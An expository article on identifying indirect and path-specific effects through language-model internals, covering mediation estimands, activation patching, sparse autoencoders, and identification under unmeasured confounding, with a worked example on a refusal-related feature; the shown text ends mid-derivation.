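# Identifying path-specific effects through a neural network's internal features under confounding, measurement error and no-interaction assumptions

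## Indirect effects, internal features and what it means to identify an effect

Mediation analysis is the part of causal inference that studies how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable between them. Researchers developed the methods in the social and biomedical sciences, where the three variables might be a drug, a side effect and recovery. Since about 2020, researchers studying the internals of neural networks have used the same definitions to investigate which parts of a model carry an effect from its input to its output.

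Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) give a typical example in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", a language model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% as the next word and "she" about 22.4%. Changing "nurse" to "man" changes these figures to 31.5% and 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from about 0.14 to about 13.1. To study how much of that change passes through one particular neuron, mediation analysis treats the swapped word as the exposure (A), the neuron's value as the mediator (M) and the ratio as the outcome (Y).

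The question has at least two answers, depending on what happens to the rest of the input while the neuron changes. Whether a researcher can find either answer depends on the evidence, and being able to rerun the model is much better than having only a log of its past activations.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Let a be the active level of the exposure ("man") and a* its baseline ("nurse"). M(a) is the mediator's value when the exposure is a, and Y(a, m) is the outcome when the exposure is set to a and the mediator to m. Y(a) is short for Y(a, M(a)), the outcome when only the exposure is set. The total effect is the mean of Y(a) − Y(a*) over the study's units, which may be patients or prompts.

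Separating out the mediator's share takes a stranger quantity, Y(a, M(a*)): the outcome with the exposure active and the mediator at the value it would have had at baseline. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, trace such nested counterfactuals to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992. With E for the mean, the total effect splits into

- the natural indirect effect, NIE = E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a, M(a*))]
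- the natural direct effect, NDE = E[Y(a, M(a*))] − E[Y(a*, M(a*))]

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the outcome under exposure minus the outcome when the exposure stays active but the mediator returns to its baseline value. The natural direct effect (NDE) is that second outcome minus the outcome when both are at baseline. The second outcome cancels when the two effects are added, so they sum to the total effect however nonlinear the system is.

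The mediator can also move while the exposure stays at baseline. That gives another indirect effect, with another direct effect to match:

- the pure indirect effect, PIE = E[Y(a*, M(a))] − E[Y(a*, M(a*))]
- the total direct effect, E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a*, M(a))]

The two splits give the same components if the exposure and mediator do not interact on the additive scale, meaning that changing one shifts the mean outcome by the same amount at every value of the other. If they do interact, the components generally differ, as *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) notes.

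The NIE and PIE can differ widely. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, originally from 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. The total effect of treatment on recovery is then 1. If the patient takes the drug without aspirin, they no longer recover, so the NIE is 1. Giving the patient aspirin without the drug has no effect, so the PIE is 0. The two values differ because recovery requires both the drug and aspirin, and only the NIE includes this joint effect. Statisticians call the difference, NIE − PIE, the mediated interaction (INT).

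Pearl used the patient to show that natural and controlled direct effects can differ. The natural direct effect is zero here because the aspirin stays at its untreated level of none. A controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter fixes everyone's aspirin at one chosen dose, is not zero if that dose is enough for the drug to work. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because there is no variable an experimenter could hold fixed to block the direct route and leave the indirect one open. This is why their definition needs a nested counterfactual.

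Authors use the name "natural indirect effect" for both contrasts. Pearl withholds the treatment and gives each patient the aspirin he or she would have taken under it, which is the PIE, and Vig and colleagues follow Pearl. Steen and Vansteelandt keep the exposure active, as do Fulcher, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018) in *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) in *Causal Abstraction*, a general theory of when a simple causal model describes a network faithfully. Robins and Greenland's earlier terms, "total" and "pure" indirect effects, were clearer. Two papers that report different "NIEs" for the same component may have measured different things, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. From here on, NIE means the contrast with the exposure active and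 PIE the contrast with the exposure at baseline.

Direct and indirect effects are both examples of path-specific effects: the part of an exposure's effect that runs along a chosen route, or set of routes, through a causal graph. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate them with a trial of job-search workshops for unemployed people. The workshop (A) may raise a person's confidence (L), confidence may help the person find work (M), and both may improve mental health (Y). The indirect effect through finding work gathers two routes, A→M→Y and A→L→M→Y. A researcher who wants A→M→Y alone has to nest one level deeper and compare Y(a*) with

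Y(a*, L(a*), M(a, L(a*)))

Here confidence stays at baseline everywhere, even where it affects finding work, and the workshop acts only through its direct link to M. Ordinary experiments cannot identify some path-specific effects because of a recanting witness, a variable that the exposure affects and that lies both on the path of interest and on a path that bypasses the mediator.

### What it takes to infer an indirect effect from data

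Once an effect is defined, data and assumptions identify it if together they leave only one possible value for it. Natural effects are hard to identify because nobody observes Y(a, M(a*)) in a person. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, noted that one would have to test the same patients twice, treated and untreated, and that this is rarely feasible.

Fulcher and colleagues list the standard conditions that fill the gap. C stands for measured characteristics that precede the exposure.

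- Consistency: the mediator observed in a unit with exposure a is M(a), and the outcome observed with exposure a and mediator value m is Y(a, m).
- No unmeasured confounding of exposure and mediator: among units with the same C, M(a*) is independent of A.
- No unmeasured confounding of exposure and outcome: among units with the same C, Y(a, m) is independent of A.
- No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome: among units with the same A and C, Y(a, m) is independent of M(a*), for every m and every pair of levels a and a*.

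Randomising the exposure removes its confounding with the mediator and with the outcome, but the mediator and the outcome can still be confounded with each other. In a perfectly randomised drug trial where aspirin use is the mediator, more anxious patients might still take more aspirin and recover more slowly.

The mediator–outcome condition also covers the case where a and a* differ, so it relates a person's outcome in a world with the exposure to the same person's mediator in a world without it. Statisticians call this cross-world independence. Suppose that in each of two populations, half the people would have M(a*) = 1 and half M(a*) = 0. Under the active exposure, half the people do well only with the mediator on, and half only with it off. In the first population, the people with M(a*) = 1 are exactly those who do well with the mediator on, so Y(a, M(a*)) is 1 for everyone. In the second,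 they are exactly those who do well with it off, so Y(a, M(a*)) is 0 for everyone. The populations are otherwise alike. If experimenters set the active exposure and the mediator by hand, the mean outcome is 0.5 in both populations, whichever mediator value they choose. At baseline, the mediator is on in half the people in both. We therefore can't distinguish the populations with any trial, yet their natural effects differ by the full range of the outcome. Someone who assumed cross-world independence would compute a mean of 0.5 for Y(a, M(a*)) in both populations, which is wrong for each.

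*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) reports that critics object to the cross-world independence assumption mainly because even an experiment cannot verify it. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a practical example in which the assumption fails even though no consequence of the exposure confounds the mediator and outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt explain how researchers often make the assumption without noticing. An analyst writes the mediator M as a function of the exposure A and an error term, writes the outcome Y as a function of A, M and another error term, and assumes that the errors are independent. Y(a, m) then depends only on the outcome's error and M(a*) only on the mediator's, so assuming independent errors implies that Y(a, m) and M(a*) are independent across worlds.

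With the conditions granted, the derivation takes three lines. Within a level of C:

E[Y(a, M(a*))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a*) = m] · P(M(a*) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] · P(M(a*) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a*)

The opening line sorts people by the value their mediator would take at baseline. It also uses a piece of consistency that *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) lists separately: if M(a*) happens to equal m, then Y(a, M(a*)) equals Y(a, m). Cross-world independence removes the condition on M(a*). The remaining assumptions then turn potential outcomes into observed frequencies. Subtracting the result from the same expression with a in both places gives the mediation formula:

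NIE = Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · [P(M = m | A = a) − P(M = m | A = a*)]

With covariates, one averages this over the distribution of C.

For a mediator that is either on or off the arithmetic is short. Suppose the exposure is whether a request mentions a weapon, the mediator is whether some feature inside a model is on, and the outcome is whether the model refuses. In made-up records, the feature is on for 80% of the requests that mention a weapon and 30% of the others. The refusal rates are:

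| | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon mentioned (a) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No weapon (a*) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The mean of Y(a) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Giving the feature its baseline frequency changes this to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the NIE is 0.20. The mean of Y(a*) is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.26, which makes the total effect 0.56 and the NDE 0.36. The PIE uses the bottom row and equals (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) − 0.26 = 0.10. The feature therefore carries about 36% of the total effect if we use the NIE and 18% if we use the PIE, with the same records and assumptions.

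### Features inside a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) read the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, while MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Because components add to the stream and do not overwrite it, information already there can reach later layers without passing through a given component. Every head or neuron therefore has a bypass, a set of routes from input to output that go around it, and a direct effect is the effect along that bypass.

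An activation is any of the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, and a neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Neurons are convenient mediators because researchers can test each one in turn. But Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that neurons are often poor mediators because a single neuron may be active for capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Models appear to store many concepts as directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. These directions are not supplied with the model, so researchers have to find them.

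One tool is the probe, a simple, usually linear model trained to predict a labelled property from activations. A probe for grammatical gender might take a weighted sum of the activations of a few thousand neurons and return a score. Mueller and colleagues warn that this method produces many false positives, because an activation can correlate with a concept even if the model never uses that activation to convey it.

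Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector h, up to a constant offset, as

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

where the d's are fixed directions, often many thousands of them, and the z's are coefficients, nearly all zero on any given input. Each coefficient is a latent. The remainder e is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it is never quite zero. Many latents turn out to have a meaning people can recognise. But as Mueller and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance what the model's true features are, so the quality of reconstruction serves as a stand-in for having found them.

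### Activation patching

Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to the internal components of language models, and Mueller and colleagues credit them with popularizing causal work on such components. Researchers now call their basic operation activation patching. In the nurse example, a researcher runs the model on "The man said that" and saves the value of the chosen neuron at the word "man". The researcher then runs the model on "The nurse said that", but overwrites the same neuron at "nurse" with the saved value and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The output of this second run is Y(a*, M(a)), and comparing it with the ordinary output for "nurse" gives the PIE for that prompt.

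They did this mainly in versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, using 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, for a total of 2,873 prompts. The definitions above use plain differences, but they expressed each effect as a proportional change in the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so the nurse example has a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They report that their findings held up under other measures. The average total effect was about 112 for GPT-2 small and 0.12 for the same architecture with random weights, so the bias came from training.

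Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. For attention heads, the team used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and patched each head's attention weights. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching every head. In the same model, the effects of patching neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, but patching all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3.

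Patching also works the other way round. Vaidvanathan and colleagues set out what each direction measures:

- Denoising: run the model on the baseline input and insert the active value of the mediator. This gives Y(a*, M(a)), and from it the PIE.
- Noising: run the model on the active input and insert the baseline value. This gives Y(a, M(a*)), and from it the NIE.

The names come from calling the active prompt "clean" and the baseline prompt "corrupted". Noising is now the usual choice for ranking components. Two ordinary runs and two patched runs are enough for every effect defined so far, except those that need deeper nesting. For those, researchers use path patching, which passes a value from one run to selected receiving components only, then puts the results into a further run. Geiger and colleagues describe this as a chain of interchange interventions, their term for activation patches.

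Patching an SAE latent takes more care, because a latent is not part of the model's computation. The experimenter encodes the activation, changes the coefficient and decodes the result back into the model. Even if no coefficient changes, the decoded vector differs from the original because it omits the SAE's error, e. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edit with a run that encodes and decodes without any edit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, instead keep e and add only the change along the latent's direction. Without one of these precautions, the measured effect mixes the latent's contribution with the SAE's error.

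### Computing an effect and inferring one

A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output probabilities each time it runs on the same prompt, apart from rounding. This removes the difficulty Pearl described. The experimenter can observe the same "patient" both treated and untreated, and can read the mediator in one condition and write it into the other. Vig and colleagues noted in 2020 that they could compute causal effects fairly simply because their outcome for a sentence is available under any intervention.

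Cross-world independence is then unnecessary. A drug trial needs that assumption because the relationship between one person's M(a*) and the same person's Y(a, m) is unknown. Here the researcher measures both for each prompt, then averages across prompts. In the example of the two populations, patching would return 1 for every unit in one and 0 for every unit in the other. Mediator-outcome confounding is not a problem either, because the experimenter alone sets the patched value. Only ordinary sampling error remains. The prompts are a sample from some larger set, and if the outcome is generated text rather than a probability, each condition needs repeated draws.

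Computing the effect exactly does not settle how to interpret it or whether it is the effect worth knowing. A patched run combines one prompt's activation with another prompt's residual stream, and there may be no natural prompt that would put the model in that state. The result also depends on the pair of prompts, so comparing "man" with "nurse" may give a different effect from comparing "man" with "person".

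*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network together with a distribution of inputs as a structural causal model, and recording activations as drawing samples from that model's observational distribution. A researcher with only these recordings is in the same position as an epidemiologist with observational data, and arguably a worse one, because all the randomness in the recordings comes from the prompts. If two requests both mention a weapon and the feature is on in only one of them, some other difference in wording caused this, and that difference may also change the refusal rate through a path that bypasses the feature. The independent error terms that usually justify cross-world independence are therefore hard to defend, since both "errors" consist of the rest of the same prompt. Adjusting for the entire prompt does not help, because the mediator then has only one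 value, which leaves nothing to compare. The researcher has to choose some summary C of the prompt and assume that adjusting for it is enough.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the corresponding warning about probes. A probe's accuracy in predicting refusal from some layer doesn't show whether that layer influences refusal. It may, but it is equally possible that earlier layers encode a different concept that affects both the activations there and the refusal.

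Even without confounding, a log may not determine the effects of interventions. Guo and colleagues prove this by construction. Let F map an activation vector to the output, and suppose the recorded vectors vary only in certain directions. Add to F a linear term that is zero along all of those directions and at the recorded points. The new function agrees with F on every recorded vector, so every correlation, probe weight or significance test is unchanged. But an edit that moves the activation outside the recorded directions can now have a different first-order effect, of any size and either sign. Ruling out these alternatives requires a restriction on which functions are possible or access to the model itself. The mediation formula has a related limitation. It needs the mean outcome under the active exposure at each mediator value that is common at baseline, and a log may contain no such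 combination.

Probes and SAE latents fall between the two situations. A researcher with access to the model can edit along a probe's direction, or change a latent, and compute exactly how the output changes. This identifies the effect of the edit but not yet the effect of "the model's representation of gender", because the direction may capture only part of that representation or may also carry something else. For a claim about the concept, the probe score or latent is a measurement of the mediator, not the mediator itself, and the researcher needs an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest in the statistical literature is classical measurement error, which is noise with mean zero that is independent of every other variable.

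## When something unmeasured affects both the prompt and the output

The mediation formula requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the exposure and the outcome. This is hard to believe for a log of real requests to a language model. People who mention a weapon may also be angrier than other users, or more likely to say that they are writing a novel, and the anger or the mention of a novel can also affect the model's output. Simply comparing requests with and without weapons then gives the wrong total effect. Fulcher and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the indirect effect can still be identified.

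### The mediation formula without the confounder

Let W be the unmeasured variable. Fulcher and colleagues drop the requirement that the measured characteristics C account for all confounding of exposure and outcome, and put three conditions on W in its place:

- Among units with the same C and W, Y(a, m) is independent of A. In other words, C and W together account for the confounding.
- W does not affect the mediator except through the exposure: among units with the same A and C, M is independent of W.
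- There is no additive interaction between M and W. Moving the mediator from 0 to m changes the mean outcome by an amount γ(a, m) that is the same at every value of W.

The other conditions stay, including cross-world independence. The ordinary mediation formula then still gives the NIE, and existing software for it needs no change.

To see why, leave C out of the notation and write g(a, w) for the mean outcome when the exposure is a, the mediator is 0 and W is w. The third condition gives

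E[Y | A = a, M = m, W = w] = g(a, w) + γ(a, m)

Suppose first that the analyst had recorded W. The usual argument would then apply within each level of W, and averaging over the whole population would give

E[Y(a, M(a))] = E[g(a, W)] + Σₘ γ(a, m) · P(M = m | A = a)

E[Y(a, M(a*))] = E[g(a, W)] + Σₘ γ(a, m) · P(M = m | A = a*)

The mediator's frequencies do not depend on W here because of the second condition. Subtracting one line from the other removes E[g(a, W)]:

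NIE = Σₘ γ(a, m) · [P(M = m | A = a) − P(M = m | A = a*)]

An analyst without W has only the mean outcome at each combination of exposure and mediator. Among units with exposure a, the second condition makes the mix of W the same at every value of the mediator, so

E[Y | A = a, M = m] = E[g(a, W) | A = a] + γ(a, m)

The first term averages only over the units that had exposure a, when it should average over everyone. This error is the same for every m, and the bracketed differences in the mediation formula sum to zero over m, so the term drops out and the formula gives the same NIE as before.

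The derivation also shows why only the contrast is identified, and not the two means themselves. Each mean contains E[g(a, W)], which depends on the distribution of W in the whole population, but the data give only its average among units with exposure a. Both means are therefore off by the same amount. The natural direct effect and the total effect compare a mean at a with a mean at a*, where the errors generally differ, so both remain confounded. An analyst can therefore report the size of the indirect effect but not its share of the total effect. The PIE is also identified, by the same argument with the exposure held at a*, and so is the mediated interaction.

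The result allows the exposure to interact with both the mediator and W, because γ(a, m) can depend on a and g(a, w) can have any shape. In the earlier refusal example, the feature raised the refusal rate by 0.4 when the request mentioned a weapon and by 0.2 otherwise, which is allowed. Anger could also matter more in requests that mention weapons. However, the feature must have the same effect in angry and calm requests that have the same exposure.

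Fulcher and colleagues published the paper in *Epidemiology* in 2019. Their 2018 preprint states the second condition as independence of M and W given C alone. This would rarely hold, because W affects A and A affects M, so W and M are normally correlated unless A is held fixed. They are correlated in the preprint's simulation. The proof replaces the distribution of W given A, M and C with its distribution given A and C, which requires independence given both A and C, as in the list above.

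In the simulation, W has a standard normal distribution, the probability of exposure rises with W along a logistic curve, and the outcome is A + M − W plus noise. The true NIE is 1. Over 2,000 data sets of 1,000 units each, an ordinary regression that ignored W had a bias of −0.2%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth 95.8% of the time. A regression that included W performed almost identically. By contrast, the difference in mean outcome between exposed and unexposed units is about 1.17 in this population, while the true total effect is 2. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it can't show whether the third condition is plausible, because its outcome model was built without an interaction. Fulcher and colleagues note that their conditions place no restriction on the distribution of the observed variables, so logged data can't contradict those conditions without a further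 assumption.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, an analyst may prefer the ratio of the two probabilities, Pr[Y(a, M(a)) = 1] / Pr[Y(a, M(a*)) = 1]. The third condition then becomes multiplicative, so moving the mediator from 0 to m must multiply the probability of the outcome by the same factor at every value of W. Both probabilities then contain the unknown average of g(a, W) as a factor, which cancels in the ratio. It cancels only within a level of C, because the average can differ between levels. The result therefore applies to the risk ratio among units with the same C, while the additive result also applies to the average over C. Fulcher and colleagues also prove versions for survival times, using hazard differences or, if the outcome stays rare, hazard ratios.

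The additive and multiplicative conditions rarely both hold. Suppose a feature raises the refusal rate for calm requests from 0.2 to 0.4, and the rate for angry requests is 0.4 with the feature off. With the feature on, the rate for angry requests must be 0.6 under the additive condition and 0.8 under the multiplicative one. The two agree only if the feature has no effect on refusals of calm requests or anger has no effect when the feature is off. Analysts therefore have to choose a scale. The choice matters for language models because they compute raw scores called logits and then convert them to probabilities, and a feature that always adds the same amount to a logit will generally add different amounts to the probability.

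### When the confounder changes the mediator's effect

A small example shows how the formula fails. Suppose W is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the probability of exposure is 0.8 when W is 1 and 0.2 when W is 0. Exposure raises the mediator M by 1, M also has random variation of its own, and each unit of M raises Y by 1 + dW, where d is the interaction between M and W.

Half of the population has W = 1, so the true NIE and the true PIE are both 1 + 0.5d. The mediation formula instead uses the slope of the outcome on the mediator within one exposure group. For the NIE, it uses the slope among exposed units, of whom 80% have W = 1, and gives 1 + 0.8d. For the PIE, it uses the slope among unexposed units, of whom 20% have W = 1, and gives 1 + 0.2d.

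| d | True NIE and PIE | NIE from the formula | PIE from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The answers agree only at d = 0. When d is −2, the mediator's positive and negative effects cancel out across the population, yet the formula gives a negative NIE and a positive PIE. It also gives a mediated interaction of 0.6d, even though the exposure and the mediator do not interact.

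The error in the NIE is 0.3d, the interaction d multiplied by the excess share of W = 1 among exposed units (0.8 − 0.5). A moderate interaction therefore causes little error if the exposure is almost balanced with respect to W. The value 1 + 0.8d is still correct as the mean indirect effect among the units that actually had the exposure. An analyst who doubts that d is zero can estimate the effect for that group instead, or the related population intervention indirect effect, which Fulcher and colleagues recommend in this situation.

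A 2017 result by Tchetgen Tchetgen and Phiri replaces the condition on exposure–outcome confounding with the condition that, without the exposure, the mediator would have the same value in everyone. This is reasonable when the exposure is a disease and the mediator is a medicine that healthy people never take. An SAE latent that is zero on every baseline prompt would also meet this condition.

*Identifying Direct Causal Effects Under Unmeasured Exposure-Mediator Confounding* (Boileau, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) cites Fulcher's result and develops a counterpart to it. The paper gives conditions under which the natural direct effect can still be identified when an unmeasured variable affects both the exposure and the mediator, and applies them to a study of Covid vaccination in which most participants lacked a measurement of antibodies from past infection. *Semiparametric Mediation Analysis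 with Separately Observed Mediator and Outcome under Unmeasured Confounding* (Li and Wang, 2026) makes a similar no-interaction assumption about an unmeasured variable that affects the mediator and the outcome.

### What W can be in a language model

In a medical study, W might be a gene or a person's income. For a language model with fixed weights, W must be another property of the prompt, one that tends to accompany the exposure and affects the output without changing M. This is because the output depends only on the prompt and on the random draws that select each word, and those draws are independent of the prompt. A user's mood or purpose can affect the output only by changing the prompt. "Prompt" here means everything the model receives, including a developer's hidden instructions and the earlier part of the conversation.

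The way people assemble a log can also introduce confounders. If the log pools several versions of a model and users' habits changed between versions, the version is correlated with the exposure and affects the output. It probably affects the activations too, which would break the second condition. If another model grades the outputs and its input includes the prompts, a property of the prompt can influence the grade without passing through the first model.

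A property of the prompt can easily affect the output without going through M, because the residual stream bypasses every component. It is harder to find a property that doesn't affect M, since an activation in a middle layer depends on much of the text and almost any change of wording will shift it slightly. In GPT-2 and most later language models, however, anything in the prompt after the word where the researcher records M cannot affect M. These models process text from left to right, so an activation at one word depends only on that word and the words before it.

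In one example, each request names either a weapon or a harmless object, M is recorded at that noun, and W is whether the request ends with "for my novel". W cannot affect M because the phrase comes after the noun. The third condition is more doubtful. Mentioning a novel might lower the refusal rate by making the weapon feature matter less, which would be an interaction. How often transformer features interact in this way is an empirical question, discussed again below.

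A researcher who can rerun the model can test both conditions by varying the prompt:

1. Write pairs of prompts that have the same exposure and differ only in W, and record M in each. If M differs, W affects the feature and the second condition fails.
2. In both prompts of each pair, patch M to a value typical of the active exposure and then to a value typical of the baseline, and record the output each time. This takes four runs per pair. The third condition requires the feature's mean effect to be the same with W as without it.

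Suppose that, in requests that mention a weapon, switching the feature on raises the refusal rate by 0.3 if the request doesn't mention a novel and by 0.1 if it does. The interaction is −0.2. If novels are mentioned in 30% of weapon requests and 10% of all requests, the mediation formula uses a mean effect of 0.24 instead of the correct 0.28. With the feature frequencies of the earlier example (80% and 30%), the formula gives an NIE of 0.12 instead of 0.14. Most researchers would accept an error of that size, but it would be much larger if nearly all weapon requests mentioned novels and hardly any other requests did.

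The first test requires only the ability to submit prompts and read activations. The second also requires writing to activations, and anyone who can do this for the prompts of interest can compute the NIE directly. The tests are therefore most useful when a conclusion must apply to records that nobody can rerun, such as archived activations whose prompts the operator has deleted. The tests also cover only the properties that someone thought to vary.

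It is often simpler to prevent confounding when constructing the prompts, as Vig and colleagues did with their sentence templates. Each template appears with every word, so the rest of the sentence is exactly balanced across exposures and W has no association with A. Confounding of exposure and outcome is mainly a problem for studies that use natural prompts.

### Adjusting for topic

With natural prompts, W is rarely missing from the records. If the log includes the full text, it contains the property, but the analyst has no variable that summarises it. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to construct one in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. They were concerned that, because toxic language is more common in some topics, such as politics, a component that responds to politics in general may appear to be responsible for toxicity.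 In their causal graph, the topic affects both the prompt and the toxicity of the reply, and the prompt affects the reply partly through the component under study.

They tested two small models, Bloomz with 1.7 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing whether models continue them offensively. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The team defined topics by turning each prompt into a vector of 768 numbers with RoBERTa, an older language model, and sorting the vectors into three clusters. The toxicity rates in the clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini. As mediators, the team studied whole MLPs one at a time, 25 in one model and 33 in the other.

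The method involves no patching. It estimates how the model would reply to a prompt q if an MLP had the activation that belongs to another prompt q′, and it does so by reweighting ordinary runs. Write n for the activation, x for the topic and f for a probability density. By Bayes' rule, the weight they give to a run is equal to

[f(n | q′, x) / f(n | q, x)] · [f(q) / f(q | x)]

The first factor gives more weight to runs whose activation would be typical of q′. The second corrects for the association between prompts and topics. Because direct estimates of these densities are unstable, the team used entropy balancing, which looks for the most even weights that remove the correlation between the prompt and the variables to be balanced. They also compressed the prompt vectors and activations to 25 dimensions. For every toxic reply, they averaged over 200 randomly chosen alternatives q′. The prompt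 stays at q while the activation changes, so what they call the natural indirect effect is a PIE.

The team plotted the effects of all the MLPs and found that adjusting for topic made the curves flatter, especially for Bloomz. They conclude that the effect on toxic output is spread over more MLPs than the unadjusted estimates suggest.

The general worry about topics is sound, but the premises of the adjustment do not fit a language model well. The causal graph has an arrow from the topic to the reply that bypasses the prompt. The model has no such route because it receives only the prompt. The topic variable is computed from the prompt's text, and any influence it has on the reply runs through the network, very likely including the MLPs under study. If so, topic affects the mediator, which means it is not a W in Fulcher's sense and is better described as part of the exposure. Holding it fixed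 answers the reasonable but narrower question of how differences between prompts on the same topic reach the output.

The weights also make sense only if every combination of prompt, activation and topic is possible, a requirement statisticians call positivity or overlap. Since the topic is a function of the prompt, a prompt from one cluster never occurs with the topic of another. If the clusters are equal in size, about two thirds of randomly chosen pairs q and q′ belong to different topics, and for each of those pairs the first factor involves the activation distribution for an impossible combination of prompt and topic. Activations are also a deterministic function of the prompt, so the exact activation from q cannot occur under q′ unless both prompts produce the same one. In the uncompressed data, the first factor is therefore zero or undefined for nearly every pair.

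Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that determinism might violate positivity, and they compress the data partly for this reason. After compression, two prompts with similar 25-number summaries can have different activations, which provides the variation required for the weights. But that variation comes from the parts of the prompt that the compression discarded, which can also affect the reply by other routes. The compression therefore makes the calculation possible but introduces unmeasured confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Entropy balancing does not reveal the problem, because the weights it fits are always positive and finite, even for combinations that never occur.

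The most toxic cluster was only about two percentage points above the least toxic one, so topic, at least as measured by three clusters, could not have created much spurious correlation. The flatter curves may therefore reflect a change in the weights more than the removal of a bias. Fotouhi and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and leave the obvious check for later work, which is to disable the MLPs they identified and see whether toxicity falls. A researcher with access to the model could also avoid the weights by patching only between prompts on the same topic.

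Adjustment remains the main option for those who have only a log. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) gives an idea of how hard adjustment is, even in an easier setting where the text precedes the treatment and is not itself the treatment. One test used posts from internet newsgroups, with a simulated treatment and outcome that both depended on whether the post was about computers. The task was to recover the true treatment effect of 2 from the text, without using the topic labels.

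Ignoring the text gave a bias of 0.153. Matching treated posts to untreated ones on all the latents of an SAE reduced the bias to 0.036, but only 0.29% of the treated posts found a match. Matching on a smaller set of latents, selected because they predicted treatment, kept 15.25% of the treated posts and gave a bias of 0.031. But its confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 65% of trials, compared with 91% for the full set. Results were mixed when each document could have several confounding labels. According to Zhong and colleagues, a richer description of the text captures more of the confounding but leaves fewer comparable units.

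The trade-off is worse when the exposure is part of the same text. A description detailed enough to capture a request's tone, topic and stated purpose may also reveal whether the request mentions a weapon, and then no comparable requests remain that differ only in that respect. Fulcher's result allows a shorter description. If tone leaves the feature unchanged and does not alter the feature's effect, the analyst can leave tone out of C, even if it strongly affects the output.

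## When something unmeasured affects both the feature and the output

The results for W do not cover an unmeasured variable U that affects both the mediator M and the outcome Y. Randomising the exposure or balancing the prompts does not rule out such a variable. Suppose a researcher writes request templates and fills each with either a weapon or a harmless object. A hostile tone in some templates, if unmeasured, would be an example of U: it might raise a feature (M) that makes the model more likely to refuse, and might also make refusal (Y) more likely by routes that bypass the feature. Among requests with the same exposure, those with a high M would then tend to be the hostile ones, so a regression of refusal on M would attribute part of tone's effect to the feature.

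Fulcher and colleagues show that an analyst can remove this error if the exposure changes how much the mediator varies, not just its average.

### Using a change in variance

Leaving out the measured characteristics C for now, the conditions are:

- U is independent of A.
- Among units with the same U, Y(a, m) is independent of M(a*). This is cross-world independence again, but within levels of U.
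- Each unit of M adds the same amount, θ, to the mean outcome, whatever the values of M, A and U.
- The exposure's direct effect on the mean outcome is the same at every value of M and U.
- The exposure adds the same amount, β, to the mean of M at every value of U.
- The variance of M differs between the exposure levels.

Consistency must still hold, and nothing unmeasured may confound the exposure and the mediator. W may also be present if it is independent of U, has no effect on M except through A, and does not change the effect of either the mediator or the exposure on the outcome. These conditions are stricter than those for W alone, which allowed the exposure to interact with both M and W.

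The conditions amount to a pair of equations, in which τ, g and h can be any functions:

M = βA + h(U) + e

Y = θM + τ(A) + g(U) + noise

Within one exposure group, the covariance of mediator and outcome is

Cov(M, Y | A = a) = θ · Var(M | A = a) + Cov(h(U), g(U))

The last term is the confounding. Because U is independent of A, this term is the same in every exposure group, and it disappears when we subtract one group from another:

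θ = [Cov(M, Y | a) − Cov(M, Y | a*)] / [Var(M | a) − Var(M | a*)]

For exposures with more than two levels, the general formula is

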